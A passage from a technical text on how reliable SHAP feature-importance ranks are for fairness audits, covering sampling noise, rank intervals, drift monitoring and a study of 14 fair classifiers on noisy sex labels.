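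Strongly correlated features are especially likely to swap ranks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports how often two features reversed order across 50 models trained on breast cancer data. For four pairs with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the rate was between 28% and 48%, where 50% would mean the order was random. A protected attribute and a close proxy could also swap ranks.

Each ranking can be correct for its own model, so such a reversal isn't an explanation error. The auditor can ignore retraining if the audit concerns one deployed model, but if it concerns a training method, such as a fairness algorithm, a single trained model is only one sample of what the method produces.

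### Noise inflates weak attributes

Random error raises the average of absolute values. Suppose that a feature's true attribution is 0.01 for everyone and that KernelSHAP estimates it with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.05. Many of the estimates are far from zero in one direction or the other, and taking absolute values makes them all positive. For a true attribution $\mu$ and an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected absolute value is

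$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\,\bigl[1 - 2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\bigr],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here it comes to 0.041, four times the true value. The effect is much smaller for strong features:

| True attribution | Expected importance, $\sigma = 0.05$ | Expected importance, $\sigma = 0.025$ | Expected importance, $\sigma = 0.0125$ |
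|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 0.03 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If sex has a true attribution of 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.05$, while schooling has 0.03 and $\sigma = 0.0125$, sex ranks above schooling (0.041 against 0.030) even though its true attribution is a third as large. Errors do differ between features. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) explained a prediction on the Adult data with a related sampling method, and occupation had a considerably higher variance than other features.

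Explaining predictions for more people makes this problem harder to notice. With 1,000 people, a 95% confidence interval for the importance of sex would run from about 0.039 to 0.043, which is narrow but far from 0.01. Even an attribute that the model ignores would have an importance of about 0.040. To roughly estimate this noise floor, an analyst can add a column of random numbers that the model doesn't use and measure its importance.

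The remedy is to reduce the error in each person's attributions before taking absolute values. An analyst who has run KernelSHAP 16 times should first average each person's 16 signed attributions, which cuts $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.0125 and the expected importance from 0.041 to 0.013. Averaging the 16 importances instead would leave the expected importance at 0.041.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* gives valid confidence intervals for mean absolute importance. The standard methods for correcting bias don't work here because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis therefore replace $|x|$ with the smooth function $|x|\tanh(\beta|x|)$ and increase $\beta$ as the sample grows, so that the difference between the two becomes negligible. However, the intervals concern the true relation between features and outcomes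 in the population, not the behaviour of a particular trained classifier, so an auditor can't apply them directly to the classifier under review.

### Repeated explanations of the same prediction

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations vary when the model and the person stay the same. They used four datasets: ACS Income (45,960 people and 8 features), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 and 10), German Credit (988 and 16) and Diabetes (392 and 8). They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on each dataset. They then explained every prediction in a test set five times, drawing 100 new background rows for each run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

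KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features. For three of the datasets, the differences between runs must therefore come from the background rows. For German Credit, the sample of coalitions could also vary, and the researchers found that the seed setting meant to control this sampling had no effect.

They compared runs in two main ways. One was the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions, and the other was whether the three features with the largest absolute attributions were the same. For each measure, they simulated random variation to obtain a threshold for substantial disagreement. By distance, the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The top three features told a different story. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, these were the results with random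 backgrounds:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets |
|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% |
| Diabetes | 30% |
| ACS Income | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% |

The two measures disagree because a tiny change can reverse the order of two similar attributions. If the third and fourth features have attributions of 0.046 and 0.045 and swap values, the distance is only 0.0014, but the fourth feature enters the top three. The distance threshold was also lenient. With ten features, the paper's formula and settings give a threshold of about 0.125, far more than the change needed to reorder small attributions.

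The top-ranked feature sometimes changed between runs. For each person, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average absolute attribution across the five runs. That feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of individual runs on German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit. For 67.7% of the people in that dataset, the top feature was not the same in all five runs.

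Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of bad credit risk of 0.94, yet two runs produced top-three lists with no feature in common. Over five runs, the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh.

Using more background rows reduced disagreement about the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it rounded to zero when the background was the whole training set. On German Credit, using the whole training set as the background still left 9% to 13% disagreement for the neural networks, as expected when the coalitions also vary.

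K-means backgrounds gave much more repeatable explanations, but these often differed from explanations based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data reference in 89% of comparisons with k-means, compared with 6% for random rows. The decision tree provides the clearest evidence because, for some neural networks, the reference run had slightly different model outputs. An analyst who gets the same ranking from five k-means runs has therefore learned little about whether it matches the full-data ranking.

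Another test, on heart arrhythmia data with 278 features, used SHAP's default of keeping ten features per explanation. On average, only about 34% to 36% of the features kept in either of two runs were kept in both. With this default, a weak attribute's SHAP value can therefore be zero in one run and nonzero in the next.

### From individual explanations to averaged ranks

All these percentages concern individual explanations, so the 49% for Give Me Some Credit is not the probability that a ranking by mean absolute importance would change. Two features may swap ranks in opposite directions for different people, and averaging removes much of that variation, but not a shift that the shared background causes in everyone's attributions.

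The evidence on averaged rankings is more reassuring, but there is less of it. Kim and colleagues compared global rankings based on 50, 100 and 300 people with a reference ranking based on up to 600, and found them stable even at the small sample sizes. They varied only the people. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) varied the background data for deep learning models and found that larger samples stabilised both individual attributions and model-level rankings. It recommends using as many background rows as possible, even the whole training set.

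### An interval for the rank

An auditor can check the rank of a protected attribute in four steps:

1. Keep the model and the explained people fixed, and repeat the explanation with new coalitions and a new random background, perhaps 20 times. Check that changing the seed really changes the coalitions.
2. Resample the explained people with replacement, keeping all of a person's attributions together, and recompute the ranking each time. This procedure, the bootstrap, needs no new model queries.
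3. If the conclusion concerns a training method, retrain the model with different seeds and on resampled training data, and explain each version with the same people and background.
4. Report an interval for the rank next to the importance itself, for example "rank 4 of 12, interval 3 to 6", and give the variation from retraining separately.

The simplest interval covers the middle 95% of the bootstrap ranks, but it is often too narrow when features are nearly tied. The bootstrap resamples as if the gaps between features in the sample were the true gaps, so an order that arose by chance can look real. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) showed that the conventional bootstrap can be inconsistent for ranks, meaning that more data may not correct the error. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against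 bootstrap intervals for ranks altogether. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) describes the milder remedy of smoothing the ranks and widening the interval.

*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) instead builds intervals for the ranks from pairwise comparisons of the features' importances. Suppose that, of 12 features, two are significantly more important than sex and six are significantly less important. The interval for sex's rank is then third to sixth. The intervals hold for all features simultaneously, which requires a correction for all 66 pairwise comparisons. An auditor who decided in advance to examine only sex needs 11 comparisons, so the correction can be smaller.

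### Testing two neighbouring features

Goldwasser and Hooker offer tests that avoid most of this correction. Their ranking test checks whether the top feature is really more important than every feature below it, then does the same for each next feature in turn until a check fails. If it stops after three successes at an error rate of 5%, the first three ranks are all correct with at least 95% probability. Their set test checks whether the $K$ highest-ranked features are really the top $K$, in any order, by comparing each of them with every feature outside the set.

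An ordinary one-sided test would be too lenient, because the analyst picks the winning feature after seeing the results. The tests therefore calculate how surprising the winner's lead is, given that it won. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, this is equivalent to an ordinary one-sided z-test at half the chosen error rate.

For example, let sex have an importance of 0.050 and schooling 0.045 in a sample of 400 people, with every other feature far behind. If each feature's absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 0.04 across people, each importance has a standard error of $0.04/\sqrt{400} = 0.002$, and

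$$z = \frac{0.050 - 0.045}{\sqrt{0.002^2 + 0.002^2}} = 1.77 .$$

At an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 1.64 and sex keeps its first place. At 5%, the threshold is 1.96, so the data don't settle the order. The number of people needed to reach that threshold is

$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.005}\right)^2 (0.04^2 + 0.04^2) \approx 492 .$$

Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of, say, 10%, but even that may be too little. If the true gap is 0.005, a new sample of 492 people would pass only about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,000 people. If the gap were 0.001, reaching the threshold would take over 12,000 people.

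The calculation assumes that the two importances are independent, although they come from the same people. If people with large attributions for sex tend to have small ones for schooling, the uncertainty is larger than calculated. With a correlation of −0.5, $z$ would fall to 1.44, and the difference would not be significant even at the 10% level. An auditor can avoid the assumption by calculating the difference between the two absolute attributions for each person and using the standard error of the mean difference.

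On each of five datasets, Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 predictions 50 times each, and the error rates never exceeded the chosen levels. Many rankings were uncertain, and for more than a quarter of the German Credit predictions, KernelSHAP or the related sampling method could not establish even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level.

These experiments used individual explanations. The tests also apply to mean absolute importance, but they assume unbiased estimates, and noise biases absolute values upwards. With enough people, a test could give high confidence that sex outranks schooling even when sex's lead comes entirely from noise. Another drawback for audits is that if the top two features are tied, the ranking test stops before it reaches a protected attribute in fourth place, however clear that attribute's position is. An interval for the attribute's own rank is then more useful.

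An analyst also should not keep adding people until the test succeeds, because repeated testing raises the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker provide a sequential version of the test that allows this, but it is more conservative and often failed to establish the order of the top five features within their budget.

### Comparing ranks over time

Some companies monitor feature rankings after deploying a model. In Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, Hardt and colleagues compared the ranking on live data with a reference ranking from before launch. Their measure is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG:

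$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)} .$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature in position $i$ of the reference ranking, $f'_i$ is the feature in that position of the live ranking, and $a$ is a feature's importance in the reference data. Identical rankings give an nDCG of 1, and Clarify raises an alert when it is below 0.90. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives a college admissions example in which test score, grade average and class rank have reference importances of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05. If their order reverses, the nDCG is 0.69.

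nDCG can miss a rise in a protected attribute's importance. Suppose the reference importances are 0.50 for schooling, 0.30 for working hours, 0.15 for age and 0.02 for sex. If sex rises from last place to second, the nDCG is still 0.94, which triggers no alert. The score stays high because the formula weights sex by its old importance of 0.02 and the features it overtook each drop only one place. If sex rose to 0.14 without overtaking age, the nDCG would remain 1. An alert also doesn't identify the feature responsible, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. An auditor should therefore track the attribute's own importance and rank as well.

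Clarify uses a 95% bootstrap interval when it checks bias metrics on live data, so that a small batch doesn't trigger a false alarm. Hardt and colleagues don't describe one for the ranking, so a ranking alert could reflect noise.

Even a real change in rank can occur without a change in how the model uses the attribute. If nobody has retrained the model, it still gives the same output for the same input, so the change must come from the people or from the explanation. In the linear example with members making up 20% of the background, the attribute's importance rises from 0.32 to 0.50 if their share of applicants grows from 20% to 50%, although its coefficient is still 1. After retraining, an auditor can separate a change in the model from these other changes by explaining the old and new models for the same people with the same background.

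A stable rank doesn't rule out a growing disparity. The attributions don't depend on the true labels, so the gap in error rates between groups can widen while every attribution stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the absence of labels as the reason to monitor explanations, since true outcomes often arrive long after the predictions. The method compares the distributions of attributions on training and new data, which can reveal changes that don't affect the averages or ranks.

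Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends running the SHAP library on a schedule instead. To check for bias, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests calculating selection rates and true and false positive rates for each protected group, and sending an alert when a gap between groups exceeds a chosen limit. Selection rates can be calculated immediately, but the other two rates can be calculated only once the true outcomes are known.

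## Reading a high rank: the study of 14 classifiers

Even a stable high rank needs interpreting. Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy, fairness and the rank of sex for the same 14 classifiers, so their results can be used to check how a high rank relates to accuracy and fairness. For some classifiers, the rank seems to have reflected how much the model relied on recorded sex, but it doesn't explain why any of them failed. This is a weaker conclusion than Ghosh and colleagues' suggestion that a high weight on sex might be the root cause of some classifiers' problems.

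### The classifiers and the data

Two of the classifiers are trained only for accuracy. Seven "classical" fair classifiers assume that the recorded sex is correct, three noise-tolerant ones allow for errors in it, and two demographic-unaware ones never receive it.

| Classifier | Kind | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Unconstrained | Logistic regression |
| RF | Unconstrained | Random forest, which combines many decision trees |
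| SREW | Classical | Sample reweighting: rebalances the weight of each combination of sex and label before training |
| LFR | Classical | Learned fair representation: re-encodes the features in a way meant to hide sex |
| ADDEB | Classical | Adversarial debiasing: trains against a second model that tries to guess sex from the predictions |
| EGR | Classical | Exponentiated gradient reduction: turns the fairness constraint into a series of training problems with different costs for errors |
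| GSR | Classical | Grid search reduction: tackles the same problems by searching a grid |
| CALEQ | Classical | Calibrated equalized odds: changes some predictions at random after training to even out the groups' errors |
| ROC | Classical | Reject option classifier: after training, favours women over men in the least certain cases |
| MDRO | Noise-tolerant | Modified distributionally robust optimization: enforces fairness for every group that closely resembles a recorded one |
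| SOFT | Noise-tolerant | Soft group assignments: replaces each person's recorded group with probabilities |
| PRIV | Noise-tolerant | Private learning: builds a fair classifier from group labels randomised to protect privacy |
| ARL | Demographic-unaware | Adversarially reweighted learning: a second model finds regions with many errors and raises their weight |
| DRO | Demographic-unaware | Distributionally robust optimization: raises the weight of examples with large errors |

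(ROC here has nothing to do with the ROC curve.)

The four tasks were to predict whether low-income Californians had public health insurance, whether Californians aged 16 to 90 had a job, whether applicants got into law school, and whether diabetes patients returned to hospital. All four datasets included sex as an input column. Ghosh and colleagues trained every classifier on 80% of the rows, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times without fixing the random seed.

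### Flipping the recorded sex

Records of sex can be wrong, especially if an algorithm guessed them from names or photographs. To imitate such errors, Ghosh and colleagues flipped each person's recorded sex with a given probability, the noise level, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They retrained all the classifiers on the flipped data and also gave them flipped values at prediction time, again with ten repetitions per noise level. However, they measured fairness between the true sexes, using the average odds difference, where positive values mean that women received more positive predictions.

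This design can separate the effect of recorded sex from that of the other features. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise level. Suppose that a model's output rises by $d$ when the record changes from man to woman, and that the other features create a gap of $g$ between true women and true men. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the women have "woman" on their record, and so do a share $\varepsilon$ of the men. The gap between the true groups is therefore

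$$g + (1-\varepsilon)d - \varepsilon d = g + (1-2\varepsilon)\,d .$$

At a noise level of 0.5, the second term is zero. The recorded sex is then random, so using it can't systematically favour either sex. At 0.8, the term is $-0.6d$, and a bonus for people recorded as women mostly goes to men.

This describes a model that responds to the record in the same way at every noise level, such as one with a fixed bonus for women. A classifier that learns from the data will adapt. Suppose that half of the people are women, that the outcome is 1 higher for them on average, and that the other features are unrelated to sex. A linear regression then learns a coefficient of $1-2\varepsilon$ for recorded sex, which produces a gap of $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ between the true groups:

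| Noise level | Gap with a fixed bonus of 1 | Gap with a learned coefficient | Importance of recorded sex in the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

The learned model behaves identically at 0.2 and 0.8, because a column with 80% of its values flipped contains the same information as one with 20% flipped, with the two values swapped.

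### How they measured importance

Ghosh and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on every classifier and dataset at noise levels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 280 combinations. They ranked sex by mean absolute importance and reported the range of its rank across noise levels. However, for a classifier that simply learns from the data, the five levels provide only three different amounts of information about sex.

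They published their code, but the paper doesn't report the number of background rows, coalitions or explained people, or whether they explained scores or decisions. That choice could change the rank of sex considerably for ROC and CALEQ, because both adjust decisions by group. The paper also gives no interval for the rank, so readers can't tell how much of its variation comes from sampling.

The study also compared whole profiles of feature importance, using the Wasserstein distance between each pair of classifiers. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For two lists of equal length, it can be calculated by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between numbers in the same position. This form ignores which feature each number belongs to, so a model with importances of 0.5 for sex and 0.1 for schooling has a distance of zero from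 a model with 0.1 for sex and 0.5 for schooling. The paper doesn't specify whether it used this form.

### Performance and the rank of sex

Without noise, most classifiers were about equally accurate on each dataset. LFR and SOFT had unstable accuracy on all four datasets, and DRO did on two. Fairness varied more. CALEQ and ROC were the least fair, while logistic regression and random forest came close to equal odds on the law school and diabetes data without any fairness constraint.

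In the experiments with noise, MDRO, SOFT and LFR had poor accuracy on every dataset at every noise level. ROC was unfair throughout. The fairness of logistic regression, random forest and CALEQ changed with noise on three datasets but not on the law school data.

Ghosh and colleagues found that sex had more weight than other features in LFR, MDRO, SOFT and ROC, the four classifiers they singled out for consistently poor performance. Logistic regression, random forest and CALEQ learned a relatively low weight for sex on the law school data. Sex came last in DRO, ARL, EGR and GSR, which did not receive it at prediction time.

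The comparison of whole profiles was less informative. Most classifiers had similar profiles, and the exceptions changed from one dataset to the next:

| Dataset | Classifiers with unusual profiles |
|---|---|
| Public health insurance | EGR |
| Employment | EGR, GSR |
| Law school | EGR, ROC |
| Diabetes | CALEQ, PRIV, ARL |

The distances had no clear relation to accuracy or fairness. LFR, MDRO and SOFT aren't among the exceptions, which is surprising if an unusual dependence on sex ruined their accuracy. One possible reason is that the distance didn't depend on feature names.

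### Evidence that the rank tracked reliance

The law school results are the best evidence that the rank measured real dependence on sex. If a classifier hardly responds to recorded sex, then $d$ is close to zero and flipping the records should barely affect its fairness. This happened with logistic regression, random forest and CALEQ. On the other three datasets, sex had a higher weight and the fairness of these classifiers changed when records were flipped. The fairness scores are computed from predictions and true outcomes, not from KernelSHAP, so their agreement with the KernelSHAP ranks is informative.

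The pattern is still only rough, with one dataset on one side and three on the other. Ghosh and colleagues also describe the average odds difference of logistic regression as rising or falling with noise, which leaves open whether the curve turns back after 0.5, as it should given the symmetry between 0.1 and 0.9. If it kept moving in the same direction, the loss of information about sex could explain only the half of the curve up to 0.5.

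Sex ranked last in DRO, ARL, EGR and GSR, which is a useful check on the procedure, since the interventional attribution of a column that a model doesn't receive is always zero. The high rank of sex in LFR is harder to explain because, according to a note in the paper, CALEQ and ROC are the only classical fair classifiers with access to sex at prediction time. Presumably, the step in LFR that re-encodes the features still received the sex column.

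Vargas and Delgadillo (2026) later studied the effect of noise, though not on the ranks, in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*. They tested logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines on four other datasets: Adult, COMPAS (criminal reoffending), German Credit and OULAD (students' results at an online university). They flipped up to 40% of the protected attribute's values, with ten runs per noise level. Accuracy stayed roughly constant. The average absolute gap in error rates fell slightly on most datasets and stayed stable on German Credit.

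Vargas and Delgadillo warn that noise may make a classifier look fairer than it is. They don't state whether they calculated the gap using the original or the flipped attribute, and using the flipped one could partly explain this effect, because each recorded group would then be a mixture of both true groups. For two groups of equal size and a model that ignores the attribute, flipping 40% of the values would shrink the measured gap to a fifth of its true size. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring fairness on true sex. Vargas and Delgadillo didn't calculate feature importance, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the pattern in the ranks.

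### Was the weight on sex the root cause?

The high-ranking group is less uniform than it first appears. Here is how the four classifiers performed in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| LFR | Poor and unstable | Mostly close to equal odds |
| MDRO | Poor | Mostly close to equal odds |
| SOFT | Poor and unstable | Unstable on three datasets |
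| ROC | Similar to most classifiers | Unfair on all four datasets |

A high rank for sex doesn't seem to consistently explain either inaccuracy or unfairness. Sex ranked high in LFR and MDRO, which were inaccurate but not very unfair, and in ROC, which was unfair but not very inaccurate. DRO had poor accuracy on two datasets even though sex ranked last. On the diabetes data, logistic regression and random forest apparently gave sex a fairly high weight and still came close to equal odds.

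#### ROC and CALEQ

ROC uses group membership by design. It defines a region around the decision boundary where the classifier's confidence is below some threshold (*Through the Data Management Lens*, which calls the method Kam-Kar). People in this region get the favourable outcome if they belong to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one if they belong to the privileged group (*BiMi Sheets*, 2025). With a confidence threshold of 0.6, the region covers everyone with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the recorded sex of anyone in the region changes their decision, so a high rank for sex mostly confirms that ROC is being applied.

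The correction could still be making ROC unfair. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) says the original method aims at demographic parity, which can conflict with equal odds. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men have jobs, and a classifier identifies all of them correctly. To give both groups a positive rate of 50%, the correction has to label 10 jobless women as employed and 10 employed men as jobless. The false positive rate becomes 0.17 for women and 0 for men, and the true positive rate becomes 1 for women and 0.83 for men. The average odds difference rises from 0 to 0.17 because the correction uses sex. But Ghosh and colleagues chose equal odds as the target for their fair classifiers, so ROC may not have had this conflict in their study.

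The noise experiments are a better test. If ROC was unfair because it favoured people recorded as women, the gap between the true sexes should have disappeared at a noise level of 0.5 and reversed above it. But ROC was unfair at every noise level. At 0.5, its unfairness must have come through the other features, unless the true sex reached the correction step. ROC's direct response to recorded sex could have added to the gap at lower noise levels, but it can't be the whole explanation.

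Another difficulty is that CALEQ's reliance on sex may result from unfairness in the original scores, whereas the root-cause explanation assumes that reliance on sex causes unfairness. *Through the Data Management Lens* explains that CALEQ picks some people in the favoured group at random and replaces their predictions with random ones. It replaces more predictions when the errors of the two groups differ more. If the original classifier is nearly fair, CALEQ has little to correct and hardly uses sex. That may be why sex ranked low on the law school data, where logistic regression was close to equal odds from the start.

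#### MDRO, SOFT and LFR

MDRO and SOFT have a known reason to be inaccurate that doesn't involve sex as an input. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced both methods. MDRO assumes a limit on how far the people recorded as a group may differ from the true group, and enforces the fairness constraint for every possible group within that limit. This ensures the constraint holds for the true group, but the classifier must also satisfy it for many groups that don't exist, which can make it less accurate. SOFT uses more detailed information about the errors in the records, so it usually has to satisfy the constraint for fewer of these nonexistent groups.

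Wang and colleagues measured how this affects the error rate. On the Adult data, with race as the protected attribute, adding fairness constraints on the true groups raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%. The two robust methods had higher error rates than a model trained as if the noisy records were correct, and the difference grew with the noise. MDRO generally did worse than SOFT, which they attribute to MDRO's conservatism.

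This could also explain why MDRO's performance didn't vary with noise in the 14-classifier study. If MDRO guarded against the same assumed amount of noise in every experiment, it would have lost the same amount of performance each time. This result is hard to reconcile with strong reliance on recorded sex, because flipping the records should then have changed MDRO's fairness, as it did for logistic regression.

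A high rank doesn't require strong reliance, though. A classifier that labels everyone negative satisfies any constraint on group error rates, so a very cautious method may produce outputs that barely differ between people. Sex could then rank first even though no feature has much effect on anyone. Whether this happened with MDRO is uncertain, because Ghosh and colleagues compared the classifiers by rank and not by the sizes of the importances.

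The poor accuracy of LFR and SOFT and the high rank of sex in both may have a common cause. Both classifiers were unstable between runs even without noise, which suggests that training often went wrong. If LFR's encoding loses most of the useful information, both accuracy and the importance of the ordinary features fall. Sex can then move up the ranking even if its own importance hasn't increased.

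#### The missing experiment

The direct way to test the root-cause explanation is to change how a classifier uses sex and see whether its accuracy or fairness improves. Ghosh and colleagues didn't do this for any of the four classifiers. They tried other settings for three other classifiers, EGR, GSR and PRIV, which have an adjustable trade-off between fairness or privacy and accuracy, and found no meaningful change in stability or resistance to noise.

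Flipping the records comes close to such an experiment, because it weakens the link between recorded and true sex. However, every classifier was retrained at each noise level, so its other weights could also change. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) proposes more direct measures, which compare a model's fairness before and after shuffling one feature, or with and without that feature in training.

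### A high rank without a gap between groups

A high rank can also belong to an attribute that makes a model's outputs more equal. Suppose that half of the people belong to group $A=1$, and that $Z$ is a proxy that equals 1 for 80% of this group and 20% of everyone else. The model computes the score

$$f = Z - 0.6A .$$

The average score is 0.2, and the interventional attributions against the whole population are:

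| $A$ | $Z$ | Share of people | Score | Attribution for $A$ | Attribution for $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The mean absolute importance is 0.3 for $A$ and 0.5 for $Z$, so the protected attribute accounts for more than a third of the total. Yet both groups have the same average score, which is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ for members and $0.2 - 0 = 0.2$ for everyone else.

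In the signed attributions, membership lowers members' scores by 0.6 relative to non-members, and the proxy raises them by 0.6 on average. These effects cancel, but taking absolute values hides this. If a developer saw the high importance of $A$, concluded that it caused unfairness and deleted the term, the score would be $Z$ and the group averages would become 0.8 and 0.2.

Changing the coefficient of $A$ shows how loosely importance and disparity are connected. For $f = Z - aA$, the importance of $A$ is $|a|/2$ and the gap between the group averages is $0.6 - a$:

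| Coefficient $a$ | Importance of $A$ | Rank of $A$ | Members' average minus the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.30 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.6 |

An importance of 0.30 can occur with no gap or with the largest gap in the table, depending on whether the attribute counteracts or reinforces the proxy's effect. When $A$ ranks first, the gap is the same size as when the model ignores $A$, but in the opposite direction.

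Equal average scores don't guarantee equal decisions. If the model approves everyone with a score above 0.3, it approves 80% of members and 20% of the others. Average outcomes are equal if the score sets the size of a benefit, or if the classifier approves each person with probability $(f + 0.6)/1.6$, which gives both groups an approval rate of 50%. A model with equal averages may still be unlawful, because using the attribute at all may count as direct discrimination.

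The example depends on $Z$ being a proxy for $A$. If $Z$ were independent of $A$, nothing would offset the term $-0.6A$, and the groups' averages would differ by 0.6. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley values of the protected attribute provide an exact test of demographic parity, but few real datasets are free of proxies.

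*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) seems to take the opposite view, suggesting that a bank's credit decisions could be called fair with respect to gender if gender had negligible relative importance. But it measures importance differently, by how much the expected output varies when only the sensitive attribute is known. In the example, the expected score is 0.2 whatever the value of $A$, so $A$ on its own has zero importance by this measure. The disagreement is mostly about what "importance" means, since a threshold on this measure limits the disparity between groups, while a threshold on interventional importance limits the model's reliance on the attribute.

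Offsetting also happens with real fairness methods, but it isn't always justified. Grabowicz and colleagues used simulated data to test several methods, including sample reweighting and calibrated equalized odds (SREW and CALEQ in the 14-classifier study). In one simulation, the training labels depended directly on the protected attribute, as they would if past decisions had been discriminatory. Both methods used the attribute to counteract that dependence and remained relatively accurate.

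In another simulation, the labels depended only on an ordinary feature that had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute. Both methods still used the attribute, although there was no discrimination to correct. Grabowicz and colleagues call this reverse discrimination. Both methods were also less accurate than a model in which the researchers had averaged out the attribute's influence. The attribute influenced the outputs in both simulations, so an auditor couldn't have used its mean absolute importance alone to tell which situation applied.

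## Reading a low rank: unused attributes, proxies and hidden dependence

A low rank for sex or race looks like good news, since it suggests that the classifier hardly uses the attribute. Even if that is true, the groups can still receive very different outcomes, because the model can get much of the same information from proxies. And sometimes it isn't true. KernelSHAP queries the model on hybrid rows, many of which describe nobody, and the outputs for those rows can hide an effect on real people. (A rank can also be low just because the group is small.)

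### Models that never receive the attribute

Removing the second term from the score $f = Z - 0.6A$ in the discussion of high ranks leaves $f = Z$, which uses only the proxy. The groups' average scores differ by 0.6, but the interventional attribution for $A$ is exactly zero for every person because changing the entry for $A$ never changes the output.

The zero correctly measures the classifier's reliance on the attribute, but it doesn't measure the gap. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, sex ranked last for four classifiers because they didn't receive it at prediction time, and the same applies to those ranks.

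Papanikou and colleagues measured how much of the gap between men and women remains when a developer removes sex from real data. They used the Adult dataset (48,842 people) and two similar datasets from 2023 census surveys, one for California (203,278 people) and one for Louisiana (20,970). On each, they trained one random forest with sex and another without it. These are the gaps, men's rate minus women's:

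| Dataset | Positive rate, with sex | Positive rate, without | TPR, with sex | TPR, without | FPR, with sex | FPR, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.029 |

The forests without sex kept 92%, 59% and 50% of the gap in positive rates, and their accuracy was one to three percentage points lower.

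Outside the Adult data, the gaps in error rates shrank much more. In California, the average odds difference fell in absolute value from 0.052 to 0.009, so an auditor who used that metric would consider the second forest almost fair. It still gave men positive predictions 6.4 percentage points more often than women. The average odds difference can be small despite this gap if a larger share of men than of women belongs in the positive class. All three remaining gaps in positive prediction rates are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the gaps in true positive rates is.

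In the Adult data, sex correlates strongly with marital status, relationship and occupation, which probably explains why removing it achieved so little. After the removal, the SHAP attributions of marital status and relationship rose considerably, and these features now favoured men as sex had done before. An auditor who searched the new ranking for sex would find nothing. (Papanikou and colleagues used SHAP's exact explainer instead of KernelSHAP, so the shift can't come from sampling coalitions.)

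The attributions roughly indicated how much removing sex would narrow the gap in positive rates between men and women. Among people with a positive prediction, the average attribution for sex differed between men and women by 0.014 in the Adult data, 0.076 in California and 0.194 in Louisiana. Removing sex narrowed the gap by 0.013, 0.044 and 0.127 respectively, so the three datasets ranked the same way on both measures. The small attribution in the Adult data was therefore a fair sign that the forest relied little on sex, but it did not indicate the gap of 0.152 that remained after sex was removed.

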